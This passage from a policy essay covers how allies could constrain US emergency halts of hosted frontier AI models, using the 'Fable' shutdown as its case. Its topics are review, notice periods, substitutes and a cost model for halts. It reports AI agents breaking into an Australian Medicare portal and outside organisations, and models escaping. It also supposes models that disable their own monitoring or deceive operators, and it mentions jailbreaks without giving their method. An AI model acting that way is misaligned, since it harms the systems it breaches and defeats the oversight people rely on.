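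Both scales measure what a person can get out of a model. Anthropic's covers only cyber misuse, so it cannot be used to grade a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. Neither scale covers a model that misbehaves without a jailbreak, so an agreement that relied on CJS scores alone would give the supplier no right to halt a model that had started hacking on its own.

### False alarms

Even a good test will produce a lot of unnecessary halts if severe jailbreaks are rare among the reports. Suppose that 1 report in 50 describes a severe jailbreak. A rapid test catches 95% of the severe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and the supplier halts the model whenever the test is positive. (All these numbers are invented.)

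Out of 1,000 reports, 20 are severe and the test catches 19 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 reports that are not severe. The supplier therefore orders 117 halts, and the share that are justified is

19 / (19 + 98) ≈ 16%.

When a test that sounds excellent indicates a halt, it is wrong about five times out of six, because so many of the reports it assesses are harmless.

Six halts to stop one severe jailbreak may still be justified if the jailbreak could help someone black out a city, provided that each halt is short. The 98 unnecessary halts would cause at most 294 days of lost service in total if a review cleared every false alarm within three days, but 1,764 days if each halt lasted 18 days, as the June controls did.

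So the rapid test should justify only a provisional halt, and a slower review should decide whether it continues. Suppose the review also catches 95% of the severe cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the rapid test. About 18 severe cases and 5 false alarms would remain, so nearly 80% of the continuing halts would be justified. However, the review would miss about one severe jailbreak that the rapid test had caught.

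Screening reports beforehand also helps. If running the prompts through weaker models removed half of the harmless reports and none of the severe ones, the share of provisional halts that were justified would rise from 16% to 28%.

With these numbers, even a perfectly honest supplier would be wrong most of the time when it halted a model, so allies should infer very little about a supplier's motives from a two-day halt that proves unnecessary. They would learn much more if the supplier kept the model switched off after the review cleared it.

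### Reviewing a security claim

Someone has to carry out that review, and governments dislike letting outsiders judge their security decisions. The best-known case on how far outsiders can review such decisions comes from the World Trade Organization. In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on the way to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. Russia relied on an exception in the main treaty on trade in goods, which lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including a war "or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that it alone could judge whether the exception applied. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review such a claim.

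In April 2019, the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* held that a country decides for itself whether an action is necessary, but that a panel can decide whether there is a war or an emergency. The country must also explain what interest it is protecting, and the action must at least plausibly protect it. Russia still won. The panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as an armed conflict.

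Later panels did find against governments. In 2020 a panel rejected part of Saudi Arabia's security defence in a dispute with Qatar about pirated sports broadcasts. In 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States refused to accept that result and appealed to a body that had no members left to hear the case.

An AI agreement could divide the question the same way. The supplier state would decide whether a danger was serious enough to justify a halt. A reviewer would decide whether one of the listed events had happened and whether the halt was a plausible response to it. The WTO's agreement on services, which probably covers hosted models, has a nearly identical exception, so governments already know the wording.

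The plausibility test would catch only crude pretexts. Washington would fail it if it cited a jailbreak that anyone could type and then cut off only Danish hospitals during a quarrel over Greenland. The June order left Americans free to use the jailbreak, but it might well pass because foreign users are harder to police. The WTO is also far too slow for this purpose. Ukraine complained in September 2016 and waited more than two and a half years for the report.

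### Who gets to test the models

Reviewers can work faster if they already know the model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, signed ten days before the Fable order, was supposed to give the US government that knowledge. According to Rasser, the order directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks and a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models the framework covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published articles what regulators may demand from a developer.

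The White House finished the framework at the start of August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Only the participating companies would see it, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it.

There is good reason to keep parts of the testing secret, because developers could train their models on published test questions and attackers would learn what to try. But that does not justify hiding who does the testing, how long it takes or what follows a bad result. Without that information, an ally cannot tell whether a halted model failed a test, passed one or was never tested.

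Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious outside checker. It has tested many of these models, and Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, says both Washington and Brussels respect it. But its access depends on American goodwill. By the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

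The reversal is welcome, but the episode shows the weakness of relying on an institute that has no right to see the models. An access agreement should give the importing state's testers that right, including during a halt, when they need it most. The institute is also not neutral, since its government wants the country's hospitals and banks to keep their service. A joint review by British and American testers would be more convincing to a third country than a review by either alone.

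### A review agency with deadlines

Rasser, of the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, has the most detailed proposal for domestic review. He wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release. For an acute threat, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order. It would have to get the claim independently validated and publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

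The response would also depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a moderate increase in the risk of misuse could lead to narrower access and better logging. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. The Amazon jailbreak, as publicly described, belongs in the least serious of these categories.

Under this timetable, the emergency review of Fable would have ended on the evening of Monday, June 15. Sceptics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in three days when its developer spends months on it. Rasser replies that the agency would only have to check a specific claim against tests it had already run. This is persuasive for a jailbreak, where the claim comes with prompts the agency can try, but less so for a model that seems to be deceiving its operators, because nobody can reproduce that behaviour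 on demand.

The 30-day limit looks too long. The whole Fable shutdown was shorter, and the limit would allow a model that failed the rapid review by mistake to stay offline for a month.

The plan also depends on money CAISI does not have. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year.

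Another objection is that the industry would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that this already happened in June, when a competitor's private report reached a cabinet secretary and two models went offline before anyone had validated it. He proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public funding instead of industry fees, and several competing accredited evaluators. These protections would not keep politics out entirely, but even a partly captured agency would have to write down its reasons.

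Rasser proposes mutual recognition among allies, in which countries accept one another's security evaluations. He would begin with an existing network of testing bodies from ten governments and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Common test standards would come next, and aligned export controls much later. The German Marshall Fund notes that the US and the EU have already committed to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity, which could give the EU a place to start.

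Rasser acknowledges that most allied bodies lack the access, computing power and security-cleared staff to review frontier models themselves. In practice, mutual recognition would mostly mean allies accepting American findings. That would save their companies some duplicate testing and give them more information about the models they use, but it would not act as a check on an American halt. For that, the United States would also have to recognize allied findings. If two allied institutes tried to reproduce the danger and could not, the supplier state might have to reopen its review or explain publicly why it disagreed. Washington would probably refuse to let foreign testers end a halt, but it might accept a duty to respond to their findings.

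### A treaty that moves the decision

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that goes much further. It would require audits for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, covering the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee these audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

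This would largely solve the problem of pretexts, since the supplier state would no longer decide alone. It would also catch dangers earlier than an emergency halt can, including those from models that developers use only internally. Its trigger is weaker, because "unacceptable" risk is a judgement and the evidence for it would come largely from evaluations. These cannot yet certify a model as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, quoting Britain's own institute. The earlier proposals they review also disagree on the computing threshold, with suggestions ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

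The political obstacle is bigger, because an administration that recently tried to stop one close ally from testing models before release is unlikely to let a network of foreign institutes pause American development. A network would also struggle to act in a single evening. An access agreement could leave the first halt to the supplier and the review to the network, which would be faster but give less protection against halts ordered on a pretext.

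### Secret evidence

The supplier state may object that it cannot share the evidence. For example, if the reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos came from an intercepted message or an informant, showing the evidence to a dozen allied governments could expose the source. The jailbreak is sensitive too, because anyone given enough detail to verify it could also use it.

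The objection is weakest for jailbreaks. A handful of testers can try the prompts in a secure laboratory and report only the score. Amazon's findings had already reached Anthropic, the US government and at least one outside expert, so showing them to a few British testers would have added very little risk. The testers could check whether the jailbreak works without knowing how Washington learned of it.

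Intelligence about who is using a model is harder to handle. Rasser's agency would write both classified and public assessments, and allies with suitable arrangements could read the classified one. That works reasonably well for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States. It would help India or the United Arab Emirates much less. But a reviewer can sometimes rely on public facts. When Russia gave the WTO panel very little detail about its emergency, the panel established most of the facts from UN resolutions and other countries' sanctions.

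In some cases, the only evidence will still be secret, and the ally will not be able to see any of it. A supplier will not give up the right to act on such evidence, and should not be asked to. But the agreement could limit how long a halt may last on secret evidence alone, perhaps to a week, after which the supplier must show some evidence to an agreed reviewer or restore access. If there is a real intruder, the developer would normally find something to act on within that time, such as an account to close.

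### Ending a halt

Nobody published conditions for lifting the June controls. While Fable was offline, Simon Willison, a software developer and AI blogger, quoted a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that lifting them might simply come down to an "attitude fix". A company would find it harder to prove it had met that condition than a technical one, such as retraining a classifier.

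Besides training its new classifier, Anthropic announced several commitments to the US government on June 30, the day the controls ended. It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to help test them. It will notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised to set up joint research teams, provide computing power for government testing and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

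Anthropic did not describe these promises as conditions, and some of them continued earlier work. Early testing and quick warnings would plausibly make another emergency less likely, but free computing power has little to do with whether the "fix this code" prompt still worked. If nobody states in advance what will end a halt, the supplier state can keep asking for more, and a developer losing money every day has a strong reason to agree. Allies should worry about this too, because users in dozens of other countries had also lost the model, yet all the promises went to Washington.

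An agreement should say what ends a halt as well as what starts one. For a jailbreak, the body that confirmed the danger should test the repair using the original technique and obvious variations, and access should return once the severity falls below the level that justified the halt. Requiring that the jailbreak never work would be too strict, because even Anthropic's new classifier misses a few attempts. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through lacks the detail an attacker needs, and 100 failed attempts from one account ought to attract attention. The tester should check both before the model returns.

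A halt should also end if the danger is no longer unique to the halted model. Suppose Washington suspends Fable because Fable can find a class of flaws that no other model can, and a month later a freely downloadable Chinese model finds them too. Attackers could then find the flaws whether or not Fable was running, and the halt would deprive only defenders of a tool. Fable's capability-gain score would fall to zero, which would remove the legal basis for the halt.

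For dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, a fixed end date may work better than a list of criteria. Researchers who surveyed international agreements for conditions under which countries might relax limits on AI development recommend setting a fixed period and having a new organisation start work at the beginning of it to specify when development can safely resume. They had in mind a long, general limit on AI, and a hospital that relies on a halted model cannot wait years. But the same approach, shortened to weeks, could suit a loss of control. If a model had disabled its own monitoring, a patch for that one trick would prove very little, and officials would not know on the first day what would reassure them. They could set a date by which independent testers must propose conditions for lifting the halt. If the testers proposed none, the halt would lapse unless someone renewed it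 and gave reasons.

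## Notice periods and substitute service

When a halt stops a hospital's software from working, the damage depends largely on how much warning the hospital had and whether it has another model to use. Clear criteria for ending the halt do not help the hospital on that day.

An access agreement can require notice of three events. When a supplier retires a model, notice gives customers time to test a replacement. When a government orders an emergency halt, notice usually has to come with the halt or after it, so it can explain the decision but can't give customers time to prepare. When a model has done something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system, notice lets other governments look for damage and decide whether to stop using the model themselves.

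### Retiring a model

Developers already give notice before retiring models. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Sometimes it gives only the minimum, as on November 23, 2026, when it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 60 days later. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but it may retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice. In October it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although both appear to be generally available models.

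Previews matter to allies because some restricted security models are labeled previews. On February 1, 2027, OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, apparently the model the EU had while waiting for Mythos. As a replacement, OpenAI recommends "The most capable cyber model available to you." The White House now partly determines which model that is for an ally.

A hospital may also get less notice than the developer promises, because it often buys access through another company. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models on their platforms, and DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers other developers' models, gives 14 days' notice. An ally should ask for a notice period that binds whichever company serves its hospitals.

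None of these promises restrains an emergency halt. OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Compliance would include obeying an export order, so an order issued to win a trade dispute would cancel the notice period just as a real danger would.

Cloud contracts have similar exceptions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises 12 months' notice before it drops a major function, but if it has to deal with an emergency or comply with the law, it must give only as much notice as is reasonably practicable. It can also suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" over a security risk, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The terms that AWS (2022) offered on the British government's purchasing site also waived the 12 months if giving notice would be "economically or technically burdensome". An ally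 should refuse that exception, since a supplier could claim it for almost any ageing product.

### Why an emergency halt cannot wait

If attackers are using a model, they can keep using it throughout a notice period. Other attackers also learn from the notice that the model has a weakness to look for. Amazon's researchers needed about two days to bypass Fable's safeguards, so three days' public warning might be enough for a capable group to find the same technique and use it. A confidential warning to governments would be safer, but governments could not prepare their hospitals without telling thousands of people.

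An agreement can instead impose duties that begin when the halt does. The supplier state would use a duty desk, staffed at all hours, to alert every allied government at the same time as the developer. It would send written reasons within a fixed time. The halt would expire on a set date unless an official renewed it in writing.

The alerts have to be simultaneous because other suppliers have little spare capacity. If Britain gets the alert a day before Belgium, British hospitals can take that capacity first.

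If the government's order to halt a model expired automatically, the developer could still keep the model switched off. A dangerous model could return if an official missed the deadline, but renewing the order would take no more than a signed page. Officials are more likely to renew every halt out of habit, so each renewal should describe what they have learned since the last one.

### Notice rules for trade, GPS and nuclear treaties

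The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* already treats acting and explaining as separate steps. It covers technical rules for products, such as a new safety standard for batteries. If a country plans a rule that could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard, it must tell the other members early and consider their comments. The WTO's *Commenting on a TBT Notification* (2024) recommends at least 60 days for comments and normally six months between publishing a rule and applying it.

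If an urgent problem of safety, health, the environment or national security arises, the country can skip these steps and act at once. It must notify the others immediately, describe the problem, and take comments afterwards. It cannot keep the rule once the problem is gone or a less restrictive measure would deal with it.

The agreement deals with product rules, so it did not cover the Fable order, which banned exports of what is probably a service. Under a similar clause, though, the Commerce Department would have had to tell allies on June 12 what the urgent problem was, and to lift the controls once a new classifier was enough to address it. An AI agreement should improve on the existing clause, which requires only a "brief indication" of the reasons and sets no date for checking whether they still hold.

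The American promise about GPS, the satellite navigation system, combines a very long notice period with an emergency power. In an early version, the Department of Defense guaranteed at least six years' notice before discontinuing the system, to encourage civil aviation to use it (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996). The United States renewed the promise in 2007 in a letter to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. In the letter, reproduced in the US Mission to ICAO's *ICAO Acknowledges U.S. Offer Continuing GPS Services* (2008), the government "expects to provide at least six years' notice" before ending the civil service, subject to funding, and calls this a political commitment "in lieu of an agreement".

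The US military can deny the GPS signal in a war zone without notice. The *2016 US Code* (2016) requires the Secretary of Defense to provide civil GPS worldwide and to develop ways of preventing hostile use. The government prevents hostile use by jamming signals locally, according to *United States Policy*, an official summary. The Trump administration's *Space Policy Directive 7* (2021) keeps the promise of free worldwide access and the power to deny it, and says users "must plan for potential signal loss".

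Foreign airlines rely on this arrangement even though it is not a treaty, probably in part because of American restraint. The United States used to make civil GPS less accurate on purpose, through a feature called selective availability, but switched the feature off in May 2000. *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* includes a statement from September 17, 2001, six days after the September 11 attacks, that the government still had no intention of using it again.

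Regional denial would not work for a jailbreak, because someone using a jailbroken model can attack a hospital on another continent, while an enemy's guided missile is dangerous near the battlefield. The notice period transfers better. Washington could promise allies a long notice period before ending commercial access for policy reasons, while keeping the power to suspend a dangerous model immediately.

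The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a country can abuse a notice period. Under Article X, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other members and the UN Security Council what those events are. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it in June, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving almost immediately, arguing that only one day of its original notice remained.

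So the notice period allowed time for diplomacy on the first occasion but almost none on the second. An access agreement should require a country that suspends its notice to restart the full period if it later decides to leave, whether that period is three months or the one year in the US–India nuclear agreement. Otherwise a supplier state could serve all but one day of the period, suspend its notice, and keep an ally one day from losing its models indefinitely.

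### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, while Fable was offline, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

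*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent then accessed both public and non-public files on the portal. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) refers to three other government systems as potentially compromised.

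OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. Officials were furious that disclosure had taken months, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done and another 29 to send the email. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by about four weeks. To avoid the rest, developers would have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens.

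According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If Services Australia had known just which system the agent had entered and when, it could have started looking for the hole. Instead, the portal was still vulnerable when the agency tested it in September, and anyone else could have found the same way in.

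Australia was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. Bot Mutiny adds that Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22.

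The duty desk that receives alerts about halts should therefore receive incident reports as well. A developer could send the affected government a short first report within a day of discovery and a full account later. Other allies would need to know that an agent had broken into a government system, but not how, at least until the victim had fixed the vulnerability. They could then decide whether to keep using that developer's agents in their own ministries. If the supplier state later halted a model, they would also have some independent evidence to judge its claims.

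### A hospital network without its model

Suppose a Danish hospital network uses a hosted American model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the Commerce Department halts the model because of a severe jailbreak. Under an agreement with the duties described above, events might go as follows.

| Time since the halt | The supplier's side | The hospitals |
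|---|---|---|
| First hour | Commerce alerts the Danish duty desk; the developer tells customers which models still work | The software switches to an older model, and staff write whatever it handles badly |
| First day | Commerce sends Denmark written reasons | Managers learn whether the danger is misuse or the model's own behaviour |
| Third day | A rapid review ends, and the halt lapses unless Commerce renews it | The network decides whether to wait or start moving to a second supplier |
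| Second week | Commerce reports on the repair and either restores the model or renews the halt again | The second supplier takes over the work that the older model does badly |
| Third month | The developer refunds unused fees and treats the model as retired for this customer | The network makes the replacement permanent or returns to the model if it is back |

What the hospital network does next depends partly on the reasons it is given on the first day. If the model was halted because criminals elsewhere used a jailbreak, the network has only lost a tool. If the model had been acting against its operators, the network also has to check whether it altered any records, and should be wary of switching to a closely related model.

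By the third month, the halt has lasted longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives before an ordinary retirement. The network should no longer have to pay for the model or leave its plans unsettled, even if the danger turns out to be real.

The staff time lost during a halt depends more on preparation than on the quality of the substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model saves staff 10 minutes on each of 4,000 documents a day, or about 667 hours of work. An 18-day halt with no substitute would lose 12,000 hours. A mediocre substitute that could handle 80% of the documents from the second day would reduce the loss to about 2,900 hours. With a perfect substitute that took two weeks to set up, the loss would be about 9,300 hours.

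### Older models and second suppliers

An older model from the same supplier is the easiest substitute. The hospital keeps its contract and most of its software, and the supplier already knows how the older model behaves in use. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the Fable shutdown in June, and Anthropic does not plan to retire it before May 28, 2027.

An agreement could require a developer to keep each model running for a year after its successor appears. Users who fell back on the older model would get lower quality, and the developer would have to reserve computing capacity for it. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but a hospital cannot use stored weights during an emergency. OpenAI already offers a similar arrangement, in which some customers can pay for dedicated capacity after a model's retirement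 date.

If a halt order covers everything a company sells, a hospital can't switch to one of that company's older models. A second supplier would help, but the hospital has to do much of the work in advance. OpenAI advises customers changing models to run representative requests through both and compare the outputs, speed and cost. A hospital with two suppliers would have to repeat those tests whenever either one replaced its model, and it would need a second contract covering patient data. If both suppliers are American, a single order from Washington could halt both services.

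### Open weights and allied developers

A hospital or health ministry that keeps an open-weight model as a fallback has to pay for servers that may sit idle most of the year and for staff to maintain them. It also becomes responsible for the model's safeguards. Open models trail the frontier. They are probably good enough to write discharge letters, but not to help a security team find software flaws before attackers with newer models do.

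Leicht doubts that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models once other countries depend on them. If they stopped, the copies hospitals already had would keep working but slowly fall behind.

An allied developer could do the maintenance. Leicht suggests that France's Mistral could serve as a joint fallback for European allies, and that this role might help keep it in business. Allied governments would in effect pay an insurance premium for a service most of their firms would not choose in normal times. Leicht wants that support to stay limited because he worries about national champions.

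How long such a fallback would remain useful depends on how its developer keeps up with the frontier. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht describes two ways to stay about four months behind. A developer can do all the research itself, which costs nearly as much as leading, or it can imitate the leading models and train on their answers, which requires continued access to them. During a long American cut-off, an imitator could still run the models it had already trained, but it would stop improving. An imitator would therefore be a reasonable fallback for a few months but a poor one for several years.

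The US government would object if the follower also published its weights. American defenders would then have only four months to prepare before every terrorist had the same capability, Leicht says, and American companies would have only four months to sell it. Mistral could avoid this by keeping the fallback model on its own servers and selling access to allies. But the Danish hospital would then depend on the French government instead of the American one, and would want much the same promises from it.

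### A joint frontier model

Allies could also build a frontier model together. This would cost about $500 billion over four years, by Leicht's educated guess. He thinks Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it together, but that no treasury would agree to pay its share today. The project would have no obvious customers, it would have to buy American infrastructure, and the US government could press its members to stop. He still calls it the only real protection if frontier models become as important as some people expect and the United States proves as volatile as some fear.

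*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey of an Uppsala University working group, is more hopeful. They propose that a small group of mid-sized economies begin by pooling their resources. Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others could supply chips or data. The proposal relies on distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on the same model, so no single site needs enormous amounts of power. They acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States, and that nobody has yet shown the newest distributed methods working at the largest scale.

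Their best argument is that an ally with guaranteed access to Mythos would still have no say in how Anthropic trains or tests it, whereas members of a partnership could decide what to reward in training and when to stop.

However, the members would have to agree on that. If Swedish testers found a danger in the joint model and Japanese hospitals depended on it, the partners would face the same conflict that allies now have with Washington, though on more equal terms. The project would also need a lot of American chips, at least at first. Washington could block further sales, but chips already delivered would keep working, which is an advantage over a hosted model.

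A $500 billion joint model is far too expensive as protection against an 18-day halt. Only the fear of a long or permanent cut-off could justify it, and the allies would still need some other protection during the four years it took to build.

### One flaw in several models

A substitute may have the same flaw as the model it replaces. Developers train their models in similar ways, and jailbreaks often carry over from one model to another. Loss of control can also affect more than one company. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, Anthropic checked its own cyber tests. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the company found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into outside organisations.

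This problem is smaller than it looks for jailbreaks, because the danger depends on what a model can do once someone gets past its safeguards. In June, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable, and nobody halted Opus. An older model is a good fallback partly because it is less capable. A second supplier's best model is more likely to be halted along with the original, since it may be just as dangerous if the same jailbreak works on it.

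Loss of control is harder to plan for, because a fault in one model may also be present in another trained in much the same way. But OpenAI ran its July test with safeguards lowered, and Anthropic had configured its test environments wrongly, so the cases do not show that the same models would misbehave in a hospital. The hospital can also reduce the risk by giving the fallback model fewer permissions. A model that can only read a record and return a summary has far fewer ways to do damage than an agent that can log in to other systems.

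A political cut-off could stop every American model at once, so for routine work a hospital network would do well to have both an older model from its main supplier and an open-weight model on machines in its own country. The older model would be easier to switch to if the current one had a flaw, and the open-weight model would keep working if Washington ordered a cut-off. Security teams have no comparable substitute because they need a model at least as good as the attackers'.

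Sometimes no model will be safe or available, and staff will work badly without one if they haven't practiced. On the invented figures above, the Danish network would lose 667 hours of work in a one-day drill without any model.

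## Whether access guarantees discourage safety withdrawals

The main safety objection to guaranteed access is that it could make officials slower to halt a dangerous model. If Washington had promised Denmark that Fable would keep running, an official who suspected that Fable was dangerous would have had one more reason to wait for better evidence. A hospital network that has practised working without its model suffers less when the model goes offline and puts less pressure on the officials who order halts.

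### How a promise could delay a halt

The objection has four steps:

1. A guarantee makes it more costly to interrupt service.
2. Some of that cost falls on whoever decides whether to halt the model.
3. The decision-maker therefore demands stronger evidence of danger.
4. As a result, some necessary halts come late.

Whether a guarantee makes safety withdrawals harder depends on what it promises. A promise of uninterrupted supply plainly makes them harder. A promise of equal access for foreign and American customers does so only when an official wants to cut off foreigners alone, and it may push the official towards a wider halt that also angers American customers. A promise of written reasons adds an hour or two of work for an honest official.

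The person who decides to withdraw a model does not always bear the consequences. In June, they fell on Anthropic and its customers rather than on the Commerce Department. A penalty paid by the US Treasury might not trouble the Commerce Secretary much, but an angry call from the Danish prime minister could.

A developer that halts a model without a government order is much more exposed to liability. Suppose Anthropic signs a two-year contract with Danish hospitals that excuses an interruption only if a government orders it, and its engineers then find a serious jailbreak. Anthropic would have to pay if it stopped the model voluntarily but not if it waited for an order, so it has a reason to keep the model running until the US government acts, which could take days. The contract could avoid this by also excusing a voluntary halt when the evidence would justify an order.

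When withdrawing a model has more serious consequences, a decision-maker may do something other than wait for more evidence. He may block one function instead of the whole model, which is often an improvement. Or he may avoid looking for evidence, because he has no hard decision to make if none is found. That is worse than a high standard of proof, because evidence that would have met the standard goes undiscovered.

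How long a guarantee delays a halt depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. If the estimated chance of a real danger rises by half a percentage point a day, an official who acts at 5% will halt the model six days later than one who acts at 2%. If investigators catch a model breaking into a ministry's computers, the estimate passes both thresholds overnight and both officials act on the same day. A guarantee should therefore cause the most delay when a danger comes to light gradually, through complaints or a series of small incidents.

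### A simple model of the decision

The trade-off can be put in one line. An official halts a model when

pH > C + K,

where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm a halt would avoid if it is, C is the cost of the interruption, and K is the penalty for breaking the guarantee. The numbers that follow are invented.

Let H be 100 and C be 2. Without a penalty, the official halts the model once the chance of danger exceeds 2%. With a penalty of 3, he waits until it exceeds 5%. If he puts the chance at 4%, he now leaves the model running and accepts an expected harm of 4 to avoid an interruption that costs 2.

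The same penalty also discourages abuse. Suppose a government sees no danger but thinks that cutting off an ally would gain it 2.5 in a trade dispute. Without the penalty, it loses only 2 by doing so and goes ahead. With the penalty it would lose 5, so it keeps the ally's access in place.

An agreement can get most of both benefits if a reviewer waives the penalty for verified emergencies, using triggers agreed in advance. If the reviewer accepts 90% of honest claims and 20% of false ones, an honest official expects a tenth of the penalty, or 0.3, so he acts once the risk reaches 2.3%. A dishonest official expects a penalty of 2.4 on top of the loss from the interruption, or 4.4 in all, which is still more than he gains from the cut-off.

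| Rule | Chance of danger needed for an honest halt | Cost of a pretextual cut-off | Cut-off worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2% | 2 | Goes ahead |
| Penalty of 3 every time | 5% | 5 | Deterred |
| Penalty waived for 90% of honest claims and 20% of false ones | 2.3% | 4.4 | Deterred |
| Penalty waived for 90% of all claims | 2.3% | 2.3 | Goes ahead |
| Penalty waived for 20% of all claims | 4.4% | 4.4 | Deterred |

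In the last two rows, the reviewer cannot tell honest claims from false ones. A lenient reviewer lets the pretext through, and a strict one makes honest officials wait almost as long as they would with no waiver. With these numbers, the government gains from the pretext once the reviewer accepts more than about 83% of false claims. The pretext is harder to stop when the cut-off is worth more to the government. If it were worth 10, the government would go ahead even if it faced the full penalty.

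The reviewer also has to judge the official's decision by the evidence available when he made it. A model halted at a 2.3% chance of danger will usually turn out to be safe, but the official was still right to halt it. If the agreement waived the penalty only when the danger proved real, he would nearly always face the penalty. His threshold for halting a model would then be about 4.9%, barely lower than with no waiver.

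The 2% threshold assumed so far is right only if the official counts everyone's losses. Suppose the interruption causes losses of 2 for Americans and 3 for foreign users, and the official ignores the foreigners. Someone who counted all the losses would halt the AI model at 5%, and a penalty of 3 leads the official to do the same. The penalty then corrects an official who is too quick to cut off hospitals in other countries. But he may also ignore foreign victims of an attack. If half the harm would fall abroad, he waits for a 4% chance even without a penalty, and a guarantee raises that threshold further.

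### The price of an escape clause

Trade economists have studied a similar problem for decades. An escape clause lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without leaving the agreement, for instance by raising tariffs when imports threaten one of its industries. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. In each period an unforeseen shock changes how hard each country's firms press for protection.

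With an escape clause, a government under mild pressure still keeps its promise. Under stronger pressure it uses the clause, accepts a penalty and later returns to the agreement. The penalty should be high enough that governments don't use the clause all the time, which would leave the promise meaning little, but low enough that a government under severe pressure doesn't abandon the agreement altogether. Rosendorff and Milner find that countries facing an uncertain future can do better with such a clause than without one. The clause also makes the first agreement easier to reach, because neither side has to fear being trapped.

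Governments seem less willing to use an escape clause when they must compensate others for doing so. The main escape clause in world trade rules requires a country to compensate the exporters it hurts or face retaliation. A country that accuses exporters of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices, can protect its industry without paying compensation. According to Rosendorff and Milner, countries had used the antidumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970.

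A supplier state that believes a model is about to help someone black out a city will halt the model whatever the agreement says. If the penalty for doing so is ruinous, the state may renounce the agreement rather than pay, and its allies would then lose guaranteed access to every other model too.

In the trade model, a government pays voluntarily and in public because it wants other governments to trust it later. The international body only checks that it has paid and tells the others. Similarly, a reviewer of AI halts would not need the power to fine Washington as long as Washington still wanted its allies' business. The threat of losing that business would be weak against an administration that did not expect to need those allies.

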